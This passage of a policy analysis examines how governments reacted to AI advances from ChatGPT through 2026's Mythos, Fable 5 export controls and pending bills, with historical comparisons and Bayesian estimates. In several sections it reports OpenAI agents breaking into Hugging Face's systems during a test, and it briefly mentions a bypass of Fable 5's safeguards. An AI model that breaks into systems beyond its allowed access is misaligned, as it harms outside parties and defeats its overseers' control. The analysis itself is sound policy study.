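GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT and was still the leading public model 33 weeks later, when officials met at Bletchley, so they could discuss a fairly stable technology. By 2026, developers were using AI to build its successors. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei's estimate that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's internal code, and his remark that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

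Suppose laboratories produce a markedly stronger model every 60 days. President Biden's order came 230 days after GPT-4. An order that took as long would come after three more models and might describe the wrong risks. Systems inside a company may change even faster, because no customers need a stable version, and quarterly summaries of them would then always be somewhat out of date.

A new model might weaken the reaction to the last one by drawing attention away from it, or strengthen that reaction by reminding legislators why they had started responding. No study has measured which happens. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, a think-tank director wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, had opened only "a brief window of attention", though the director admits to having a stake in the argument.

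### Would the next response be faster and larger?

Most of this history can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments have agencies, legislators have draft bills, and the public is worried. In *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion, one speaker predicts that members of both parties will enter 2027 convinced that they "absolutely have to do something". House Democrats planned to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won, and they won. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told reporters that members would fear voters on this issue more than they feared the industry's money.

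Public concern may add less than it seems to. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack. AP-NORC found 64% two months after the attack. Pew recorded 16% as unsure, so the two polls aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge. Most people who could be worried about the pace of AI already are. A new breakthrough would have to make them care more about it when they vote, which a question about pace doesn't measure.

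Existing institutions are a stronger reason to expect a fast response. Italy's data protection authority took the fastest binding action of 2023 when it used a privacy law that predated ChatGPT to block the service, 17 weeks after its launch. Europe's record in 2026 is less impressive. On 6 November, at least 14 weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. The attack may also have influenced the August requests, which covered outside testing.

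The law's reach is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, argue that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development. The Commission says it can act from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape from tests. Until the Commission or a court settles it, the Office's powers are least certain for internal breakthroughs, which are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

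Congress had passed no safety law by early December 2026, but that was less than five months after the July attack, so it is weak evidence against the opposing view. The United States had also adopted no binding measure five months after ChatGPT's launch. On balance, existing agencies and prepared drafts make a quick first step, probably a demand for information or a state law, more likely than in 2023. They are a weaker reason to expect a larger response, because new federal duties still need a president or a large majority in Congress to want them.

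In the table, "evidence" means polls, official records or events, and "argument" means reasoning that nobody has tested against data.

| Condition in 2023 | Change by late 2026 | Likely effect on a reaction | Basis for the change | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exposure to capable AI | Most Americans have used it | Less surprise, so smaller | Evidence | Argument |
| A product anyone could try | Strongest systems may stay inside companies | Smaller and later | Some evidence, mostly argument | Evidence from late 2022 |
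| Few rules or agencies | EU enforcement, safety institutes, state laws | Faster, but perhaps fewer new laws | Evidence | Some evidence on speed; argument on new laws |
| Weak party alignment | Voters still fairly close; president opposed to regulation | Slower at federal level | Evidence | Argument |
| Little organised opposition | Large election funds on both sides | Weaker or later federal laws | Evidence | Argument; California is mixed evidence |
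| Openness to international coordination | United States resists; EU and Canada still trying | Fewer global agreements | Evidence | Argument |
| Little visible harm | AI agents have broken into outside systems | Larger, and aimed at that harm | Evidence | Some evidence |
| Months between advances | AI helps to build its successors | Rules go out of date sooner; effect on size unknown | Evidence from developers | Argument |

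## Did later releases draw the reaction that 2023 would predict?

Forecasting from 2023 requires an assumption about what governments were reacting to. Three are common, and they lead to different predictions about later releases.

- Capability: governments react when AI systems become able to do much more. Hatz and colleagues reason this way when they expect support for regulation to jump as AI advances.
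- Access: governments react when large numbers of people can use a new system. The contrast between ChatGPT and the nearly equal text-davinci-003, which only developers used, supports this reading.
- Danger to the state: governments react when a system seems to threaten things they must protect, such as banks, power grids and military secrets. ChatGPT threatened none of these in any obvious way, so 2023 supports this reading least. It could still explain why President Biden's order made developers of the most powerful models report to the government.

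| Event | Capability predicts | Access predicts | Danger to the state predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI previews its o3 model, December 2024 | Large reaction | Small reaction | Small reaction |
| Anthropic gives Mythos to selected organisations, April 2026 | Large | Small | Large |
| Anthropic releases the related Fable 5 to the public, June 2026 | Small, since Mythos came first | Large | Large if its safeguards fail |
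| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Some, since it revealed new abilities | Small | Some, though the victim was a private company |

These predictions are easy to write once the outcomes are known, so a good fit counts for less than a correct forecast would.

Reasoning models, a type that includes DeepSeek's R1, brought a large rise in capability in late 2024. In *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. They called for immediate regulatory action, but the federal government took none. A month later, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. He had promised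 this during his campaign, so it was not a response to o3. The small reaction is only moderate evidence against the capability reading, because a new president who opposed regulation might have ignored any model.

### Mythos and the order of 2 June

The Trump administration had a clear record on AI regulation before Mythos. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 20 March 2026 the White House published a plan for legislation that would leave American companies largely free to compete with China.

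On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It limited access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and the security firm CrowdStrike, so that attackers would not get the model first. Three days later Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* When administration officials met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 17 April, even CISA, the main US cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model.

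By May officials had drafted an executive order. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the draft asked developers to submit certain models for voluntary government review at least 90 days before release. The White House planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but called it off a few hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported Sacks' fears that the voluntary review would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory.

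Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The review period was now 30 days, a cut that Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) attributes to reported lobbying. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process:

- Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
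- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order sets no period between government access and a public launch, although many accounts describe the 30 days as a period before general release. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

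Parts of this were already in place. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let a federal testing centre examine their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Voluntary testing before release therefore predates Mythos and, by the dating test used for the rules of 2023, doesn't count as a reaction to it. The NSA's role and the classified threshold are more likely to be effects of Mythos.

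### Export controls on an AI model

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around those safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, who already knew about Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* explains.

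Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was narrow. By its account, someone had essentially asked the model to read a particular set of code and fix the flaws, and the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate.

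The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

The legal basis was weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export law a strained fit, partly because the government had no export category for AI model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A Biden administration rule would have created one, but Trump's Commerce Department had itself rescinded that rule a year earlier, in May 2025.

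### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. RANE (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

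Analysts with quite different politics described the result in similar terms. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls it de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) uses almost the same words, and Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, calls it "an ad hoc licensing regime". This was close to literally true for the 18 days of the export controls. In his notice withdrawing them, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick announced that exporting the models no longer required a licence.

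After that the term fits less well, because a normal licensing system has published criteria and a way to appeal. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, found no published criteria, no defined timelines and no legal basis, only government pressure and companies' likely judgement that refusing would be worse for them than complying. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. The public evidence of licensing therefore comes mostly from two companies in one summer.

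Sacks's warning in May was a real forecast, and it came true within weeks. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI was only partly right when she told GZERO Media in April that a federal mandate to limit model releases seemed unlikely. Neither Congress nor the June order created one, but the government limited releases anyway.

The administration changed direction again on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, outside audits and reviews by company boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him calling its standards "morally binding" and praising the companies' "self-policing". The accord closely resembles the voluntary commitments of July 2023. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories have since agreed to hire external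 auditors by 31 December. The models kept improving between June and September while the government's approach became milder, which is hard to explain if more capable models simply draw stronger reactions.

### What Mythos overturns

Mythos shows that a strong reaction does not require free mass access. Between 7 April and 2 June, the public could read about the model but not use it. The Trump administration, which had spent more than a year removing AI rules, still moved to set up government review of new models. Trump's order came 56 days after the announcement of Mythos, sooner than Biden's, which came 230 days after GPT-4.

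However, three things limit the conclusion about access. The order was voluntary. The one measure that legally compelled a developer to act came three days after Fable 5's public release, so mass access may have led concerned officials to use compulsion. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are better evidence that officials would limit a model the public had never used, but by then OpenAI had seen from Anthropic's experience what could happen if it refused.

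The reaction to Mythos may also have depended partly on the mass access to ChatGPT that began in 2022. By 2026, officials had lived with chatbots for more than three years and did not need to try Mythos to believe that AI could write working code. They may have learned this from ChatGPT.

Finally, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos may have strengthened the reaction. Companies usually want to sell their best product, so declining to sell it is a more convincing warning than a press release. If a company had quietly kept a similar model for its own researchers, there might have been no reaction at all.

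The response also took a different form than in 2023. Biden's order covered privacy, civil rights and jobs as well as security, while Trump's dealt almost entirely with cybersecurity. Trump's order put the NSA, the Treasury and CISA in charge of designing the framework and gave NIST, which had led earlier work on AI risk, only a consulting role. The strongest measure was a letter to one company. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes officials apparently inventing opaque rules as they went along.

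A forecaster who started from the US government's earlier measures would have predicted its later methods roughly correctly. The government had restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022 and obtained voluntary commitments in 2023, and it used both methods again. But hardly anyone in 2023 would have expected it to use export controls to shut down an American chatbot.

The controls then caused another shock abroad. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access within days. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI.

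### Other explanations for the 2026 response

Mythos was no cleaner an experiment than ChatGPT. At least five other factors could have contributed to the response:

- The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the June controls were mainly another attempt to hurt Anthropic. That could explain the short deadline, but not the bank meeting in April. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the limits on GPT-5.6 as the answer to whether the government had singled Anthropic out. They are good evidence that it hadn't, although officials might also have restricted OpenAI to avoid looking biased.
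- Fable 5's public release. This put a closely related model in the hands of a very large number of users just before the export controls. It can't explain anything the government did before 9 June.
- The reported bypass. It could not have happened without Fable 5, so it is part of the effect of that release, much as the data breach was part of ChatGPT's effect in Italy. If Amazon's researchers had not looked, or had told only Anthropic, the controls might never have come.
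- The midterm elections. In spring 2026 only a minority of voters viewed AI positively, and many blamed data centres for rising energy costs. This gave the president a reason to act that year whatever Anthropic released. But he turned to self-policing five weeks before the vote, which is odd if voters' worries were the main cause.
- Concern about China. It worked in both directions, since Trump cited China as a reason to postpone the order, and fear of misuse by China and Russia was a reason for the controls on foreign nationals. Chris McGuire, a former national security official, told GZERO Media that the United States could hold models back only while China was months behind. The gap was then about seven months, so the same model might draw a weaker response if China were about to match it.

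The Pentagon dispute, the coming elections and the rivalry with China all existed before 7 April, so they are possible confounders. But none of them changed sharply that week, while senior officials' behaviour changed within three days. Mythos is therefore a likely cause of the first meetings, though the argument gets weaker for measures taken later.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The shock in July 2026 was an incident, not a release. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had done it during a test. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills from the days that followed, but some owed little to the attack. Senator Mark Warner introduced his bill on testing models on the day of OpenAI's admission, so he had at most five days to react to the break-in. The FRONTIER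 Act followed on 23 July, but it came from a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released on 4 June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, also dated 23 July, is a more plausible response. It would require developers to keep a way to shut down their most advanced systems, but California's failed SB 1047 had contained the same idea in 2024. The link is clearest for the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two representatives announced on 9 September. WLRN reports that they cited the break-in and wanted NIST to develop ways to identify and control AI agents.

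The September accord may also have been partly a response to the attack. It calls for controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). OpenAI's agents had done this in the attack. But Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the developers' calls for a slowdown also came shortly before the accord, so nobody can tell how much the attack contributed.

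By early December the attack had led to no binding federal rule, while a reported bypass with no known victims had led to a shutdown within days. This fits the danger-to-the-state reading if officials worry more about what a hostile government could do with a model than about what stray agents did to a company. Another, simpler explanation is that Fable 5 was a product the Commerce Department could order off the market, while at least one of the models behind the break-in was an unreleased prototype.

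### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills on the most advanced models had been proposed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
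| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main feature | Safety standards, developer liability and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Approval before any advanced model's release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Republican sponsor | Maloy | None | None; Obernolte has not joined |

In 2023 the EU already had a draft law when the shock came. In 2026 the US administration improvised a system first, and a senator then proposed the MONITOR Act, which would largely write that system into law. The SAFE AI Act would also cover models that companies use only internally, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

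The politics of state laws has changed too. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how developers build models. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the election all happened within those six months, and each could have contributed to the change.

Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 56 Senate seats, which is still short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. As in 2023, the number of new AI bills will probably jump partly because a new Congress is starting.

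## Do shocks from other fields make up for having only one case?

The reaction to Mythos gives forecasters at most a second AI case. Several writers have therefore used reactor accidents, pandemics and financial crises to judge how governments will respond to AI. These cases help only if they resemble AI breakthroughs and were not chosen because something dramatic followed them.

### What one case says about a rate

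Suppose that a fraction p of AI breakthroughs leads to a strong government reaction. To estimate p with Bayes' rule, an analyst needs a prior probability for each value p could take. A convenient family of priors is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the analyst had already seen a strong reactions and b weak ones. After s strong reactions in n new cases, the expected value of p is

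$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+n}.$$

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If 2023 counts as one strong reaction in one case, the estimate of p is (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The probability that p lies below x is then x², so the 95% interval runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or from about 0.16 to 0.99. Strong reactions might follow anywhere from about one breakthrough in six to nearly all of them. Counting Mythos as a second strong reaction would only narrow the interval to about 0.29 to 0.99.

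Suppose the analyst has also studied ten shocks in other fields and found two strong reactions, while a colleague has studied ten different shocks and found eight.

| Prior | Estimate before 2023 | Estimate after 2023 | 95% interval after 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), no comparison cases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| Beta(2, 8), two strong reactions in ten | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 to 0.56 |
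| Beta(8, 2), eight strong reactions in ten | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.55 to 0.97 |

Adding 2023 changes the analyst's estimate by 0.07 and the colleague's by 0.02. The choice of comparison cases makes a difference of 0.55, so the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

Using Beta(2, 8) also means assuming that a shock in another field is as informative about AI as an AI breakthrough would be. An analyst who thinks it is only a fifth as informative should count the ten cases as two, which gives Beta(0.4, 1.6) and an estimate of 0.47 after 2023. The size of this discount depends on how similar the analyst thinks events such as a reactor accident and a chatbot release are, which no formula can determine.

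### Two studies of past crises

The newsletter essay that called ChatGPT an early warning shot compares four main cases: the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the ozone hole, and COVID-19. It concludes that shocks are more likely to lead to international agreements under five conditions:

- an institution with technical expertise can already bring governments together;
- the cause of the harm is clear;
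- the harm crosses borders;
- governments have political reasons to cooperate;
- somebody has a workable solution ready.

The ozone hole fits the list well. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but the chemical industry held off regulation for about ten years. Researchers reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals. By then the UN Environment Programme had a framework for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes to sell.

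*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, examines the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and COVID-19. It finds that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. After the financial crisis, for example, governments created the Financial Stability Board as the successor to an existing forum. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but very little international governance followed, because no international institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure.

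COVID-19 is harder to square with this finding, since the World Health Organization had existed for decades. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that it was already weak and had no means of enforcement. They may be right, but it is easy to call an institution weak once it has failed. A fairer test would rate the strength of institutions before looking at what happened.

The essay and the Chatham House paper also disagree about what COVID-19 produced. The essay points to unprecedented efforts at cooperation and a legally binding pandemic agreement in 2025, though one with serious limitations. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as a failure that left little or no lasting international system. An analyst building a prior could therefore count the reaction to COVID-19 as either strong or weak.

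Neither study has enough cases to show which conditions matter. The essay has four main cases and five conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues have three cases and four factors: how people frame the crisis, who has legitimate authority, which institutional routes exist, and whether incentives align. By Fearon's formula, both studies have −2 degrees of freedom. The essay appropriately presents its conditions as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

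### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Control room instruments indicated it had closed, so the operators did not realise the reactor was losing coolant. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and the core partly melted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The release had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

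The domestic response was still large. The commission, which regulates American reactors, tightened its requirements for equipment, operator training and emergency planning. It set up an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day and expanded its resident inspector programme, begun in 1977, so that at least two inspectors would work at every plant. Within nine months the industry had also formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

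No treaty followed Three Mile Island, although the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) convene a group to prepare one. The IAEA had already given up on a draft agreement about emergency assistance in the 1960s. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) explains, governments expected a binding text to take time and settled for advisory guidelines that negotiators might use later. The IAEA published these as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

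A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet Union took almost three days to disclose the accident. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for experts to draft international agreements, and experts from 62 countries met from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They agreed on two conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on emergency assistance. The agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and 50 countries signed immediately.

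The guidelines contributed a good deal to this speed. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986) reports that the notification convention was based on earlier accident-reporting guidelines that the Soviet Union had helped draft.

The conventions were also narrow. A country had to report an accident only if radioactive material was likely to cross a border and affect safety in another country, and accidents with nuclear weapons were exempt. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, regards the conventions as a considerable achievement but also as a sign that governments were determined to keep national control of nuclear matters. International safety standards for reactors stayed voluntary for years, and governments did not adopt a binding convention on nuclear safety until 1994. The GAO, the US audit office, noted that some governments, including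 the American one, thought mandatory standards would infringe their sovereignty.

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | Very small release | Fallout across Europe |
| Harm to other countries | None | Contaminated food and large economic losses |
| International agency | IAEA | IAEA |
| International texts to build on | An abandoned draft from the 1960s | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 |
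| International result | Advisory guidelines | Two narrow conventions in five months |

The IAEA existed in both 1979 and 1986, so its existence can't explain why only Chernobyl led to treaties. Harm to other countries is the obvious explanation, but the deaths, the Soviet delay and the guidelines also set Chernobyl apart, and two accidents are too few to separate these influences. The accidents also aren't independent observations, because the guidelines that followed Three Mile Island helped negotiators after Chernobyl. A study of 1979 alone would miss this delayed effect, and a study of 1986 alone would give the impression that governments can write a treaty from nothing in a few months.

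How Three Mile Island is classified depends on which outcome is being studied. It drew a strong reaction in domestic regulation and a weak one in treaties. The same is true of 2023, when governments signed a declaration at Bletchley but no binding international agreement. If a strong reaction means a treaty, then 2023 did not have one, and the uniform prior gives an estimate of one third instead of two thirds.

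### The shocks that nobody wrote about

The essay's author chose cases that are well documented, often come up in discussions of AI, and differ in how much cooperation followed. Wilkinson and colleagues also looked for a variety of responses. This is a sensible way to learn how responses differ, but the proportion of strong reactions in either study depends on which cases were chosen, so it can't serve as an estimate of p.

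Shocks often become famous because of the reaction to them, so drawing on every famous shock wouldn't solve the problem. An accident that leads to a treaty gets official inquiries, anniversaries and books, while one that leads to nothing may be recorded only in a company's files. Researchers call this selection on the outcome, because whether a case enters the sample depends on the result they want to measure.

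The effect can be very large. Suppose that 100 shocks occur and 20 of them draw a strong reaction. Writers record 90% of those 20, which is 18 cases, but only 10% of the other 80, which is 8 cases. In the historical record, 18 of 26 shocks led to a strong reaction, or 69%, although the true rate is 20%. In general, if $r_1$ is the chance that writers record a shock with a strong reaction and $r_0$ the chance that they record one without, then

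$$\frac{\text{recorded strong}}{\text{recorded weak}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

In the example, $r_1/r_0$ is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4. More cases from the same record would make the analyst more confident in the wrong number.

Wilkinson and colleagues write that "durable governance regimes rarely emerge through foresight alone". Even if that is true, a planner needs to know how often crises lead to regimes. If 9 of 10 regimes followed a crisis, but there were 100 crises, only 9% of crises led to a regime. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that not every crisis changes governance. Governments also sometimes act without a crisis. They negotiated the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster in either place, so estimating the effect of shocks also requires knowing how often governments reach agreements in years without one.

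A better list would choose events by a rule that ignores the response, such as including every reactor accident above a certain severity. Fukushima in 2011 would then appear beside Chernobyl, since both have the highest rating on the international scale, although Fukushima led only to a non-binding action plan. Birkland's focusing events would be a poor basis for such a list because researchers identify them partly by their effects.

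A list for AI might include every release that clearly advanced what the public or developers could do. GPT-3, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and o3 could all qualify, and none drew a government response like that of 2023. Counting the ChatGPT and GPT-4 releases together as a fifth case gives one strong reaction in five. The uniform prior then gives an estimate of 2/7, or 0.29, which is close to the estimate from Beta(2, 8) but doesn't rely on reactors or pandemics. Counting only ChatGPT as a shock, on the grounds that only it caught the whole world's attention, would bring the selection problem back, because that attention was part of the reaction.

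### Does ChatGPT belong with accidents?

Chernobyl killed people, and the ozone hole threatened to give more people cancer. ChatGPT did no comparable harm, and most early users seem to have enjoyed it. Accidents may be a reasonable comparison for the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, when a system visibly failed, but they are an odd one for a product launch. Social media is in some ways closer to ChatGPT because it also spread quickly among people who liked it, and Congress has stalled for years on rules for it.

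Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, may be the best match among famous shocks. The Soviet Union launched it on 4 October 1957. The U.S. State Department's *Sputnik, 1957* describes American experts and citizens as shocked, even though both countries were already working on satellites and an international scientific body had called for launches in 1957 or 1958. President Eisenhower tried to play the satellite down, and historians have since found that the United States was not appreciably behind in missiles. As with ChatGPT, much of the progress had come before the event that made it visible, and the level of alarm was a poor measure of how large the advance was.

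The American response to Sputnik was quick and expensive. Eisenhower put more money into the space programme, and policymakers sped up work on weapons. Congress set up committees on space and passed the law that created NASA, which Eisenhower signed on 29 July 1958, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. He signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September, about eleven months after Sputnik's launch. In the eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, Congress passed no major law on AI.

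The education law partly repackaged an old idea. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) notes that school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, a Senate committee clerk, Stewart McClure, suggested after the launch that presenting an education bill as a defence measure would improve its chances, and its sponsors renamed it accordingly. This is roughly what Kingdon's idea of a policy window would predict.

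Sputnik did not lead to restraint. As the United States and the Soviet Union developed new weapons, talk of a nuclear test ban treaty faded for several years, and American politicians exploited fears of a "missile gap" in the 1960 election. The two countries agreed to a partial test ban only in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to nuclear war. If governments react to AI breakthroughs as they did to Sputnik, they will mostly spend more and speed up development.

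Some of what governments did in 2023 fits this pattern. Britain first planned its AI taskforce largely to build national capabilities, and France tried to protect its own developers from binding rules. But Sputnik came from a military rival, while ChatGPT came from an American company. The United States had no foreign leader to catch up with, so the comparison suits Europe and China better. For Americans, DeepSeek's R1 was closer to Sputnik because it suggested China might be catching up.

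The chance of strong restraint after a breakthrough is the chance of a strong reaction multiplied by the share of strong reactions that restrict or slow development. The chance of a strong reaction is 0.27, from the Beta(2, 8) prior. If half of strong reactions are restrictive, the chance of strong restraint is about 0.14. An analyst who expects something like Sputnik might put the share at one in five, which gives 0.05. One who expects an accident that harms several countries, like Chernobyl, might put it at four in five, which gives 0.22. These shares are guesses, but they show that the choice between Sputnik and Chernobyl can change the forecast by a factor of four, even when both analysts agree on how often governments react strongly.
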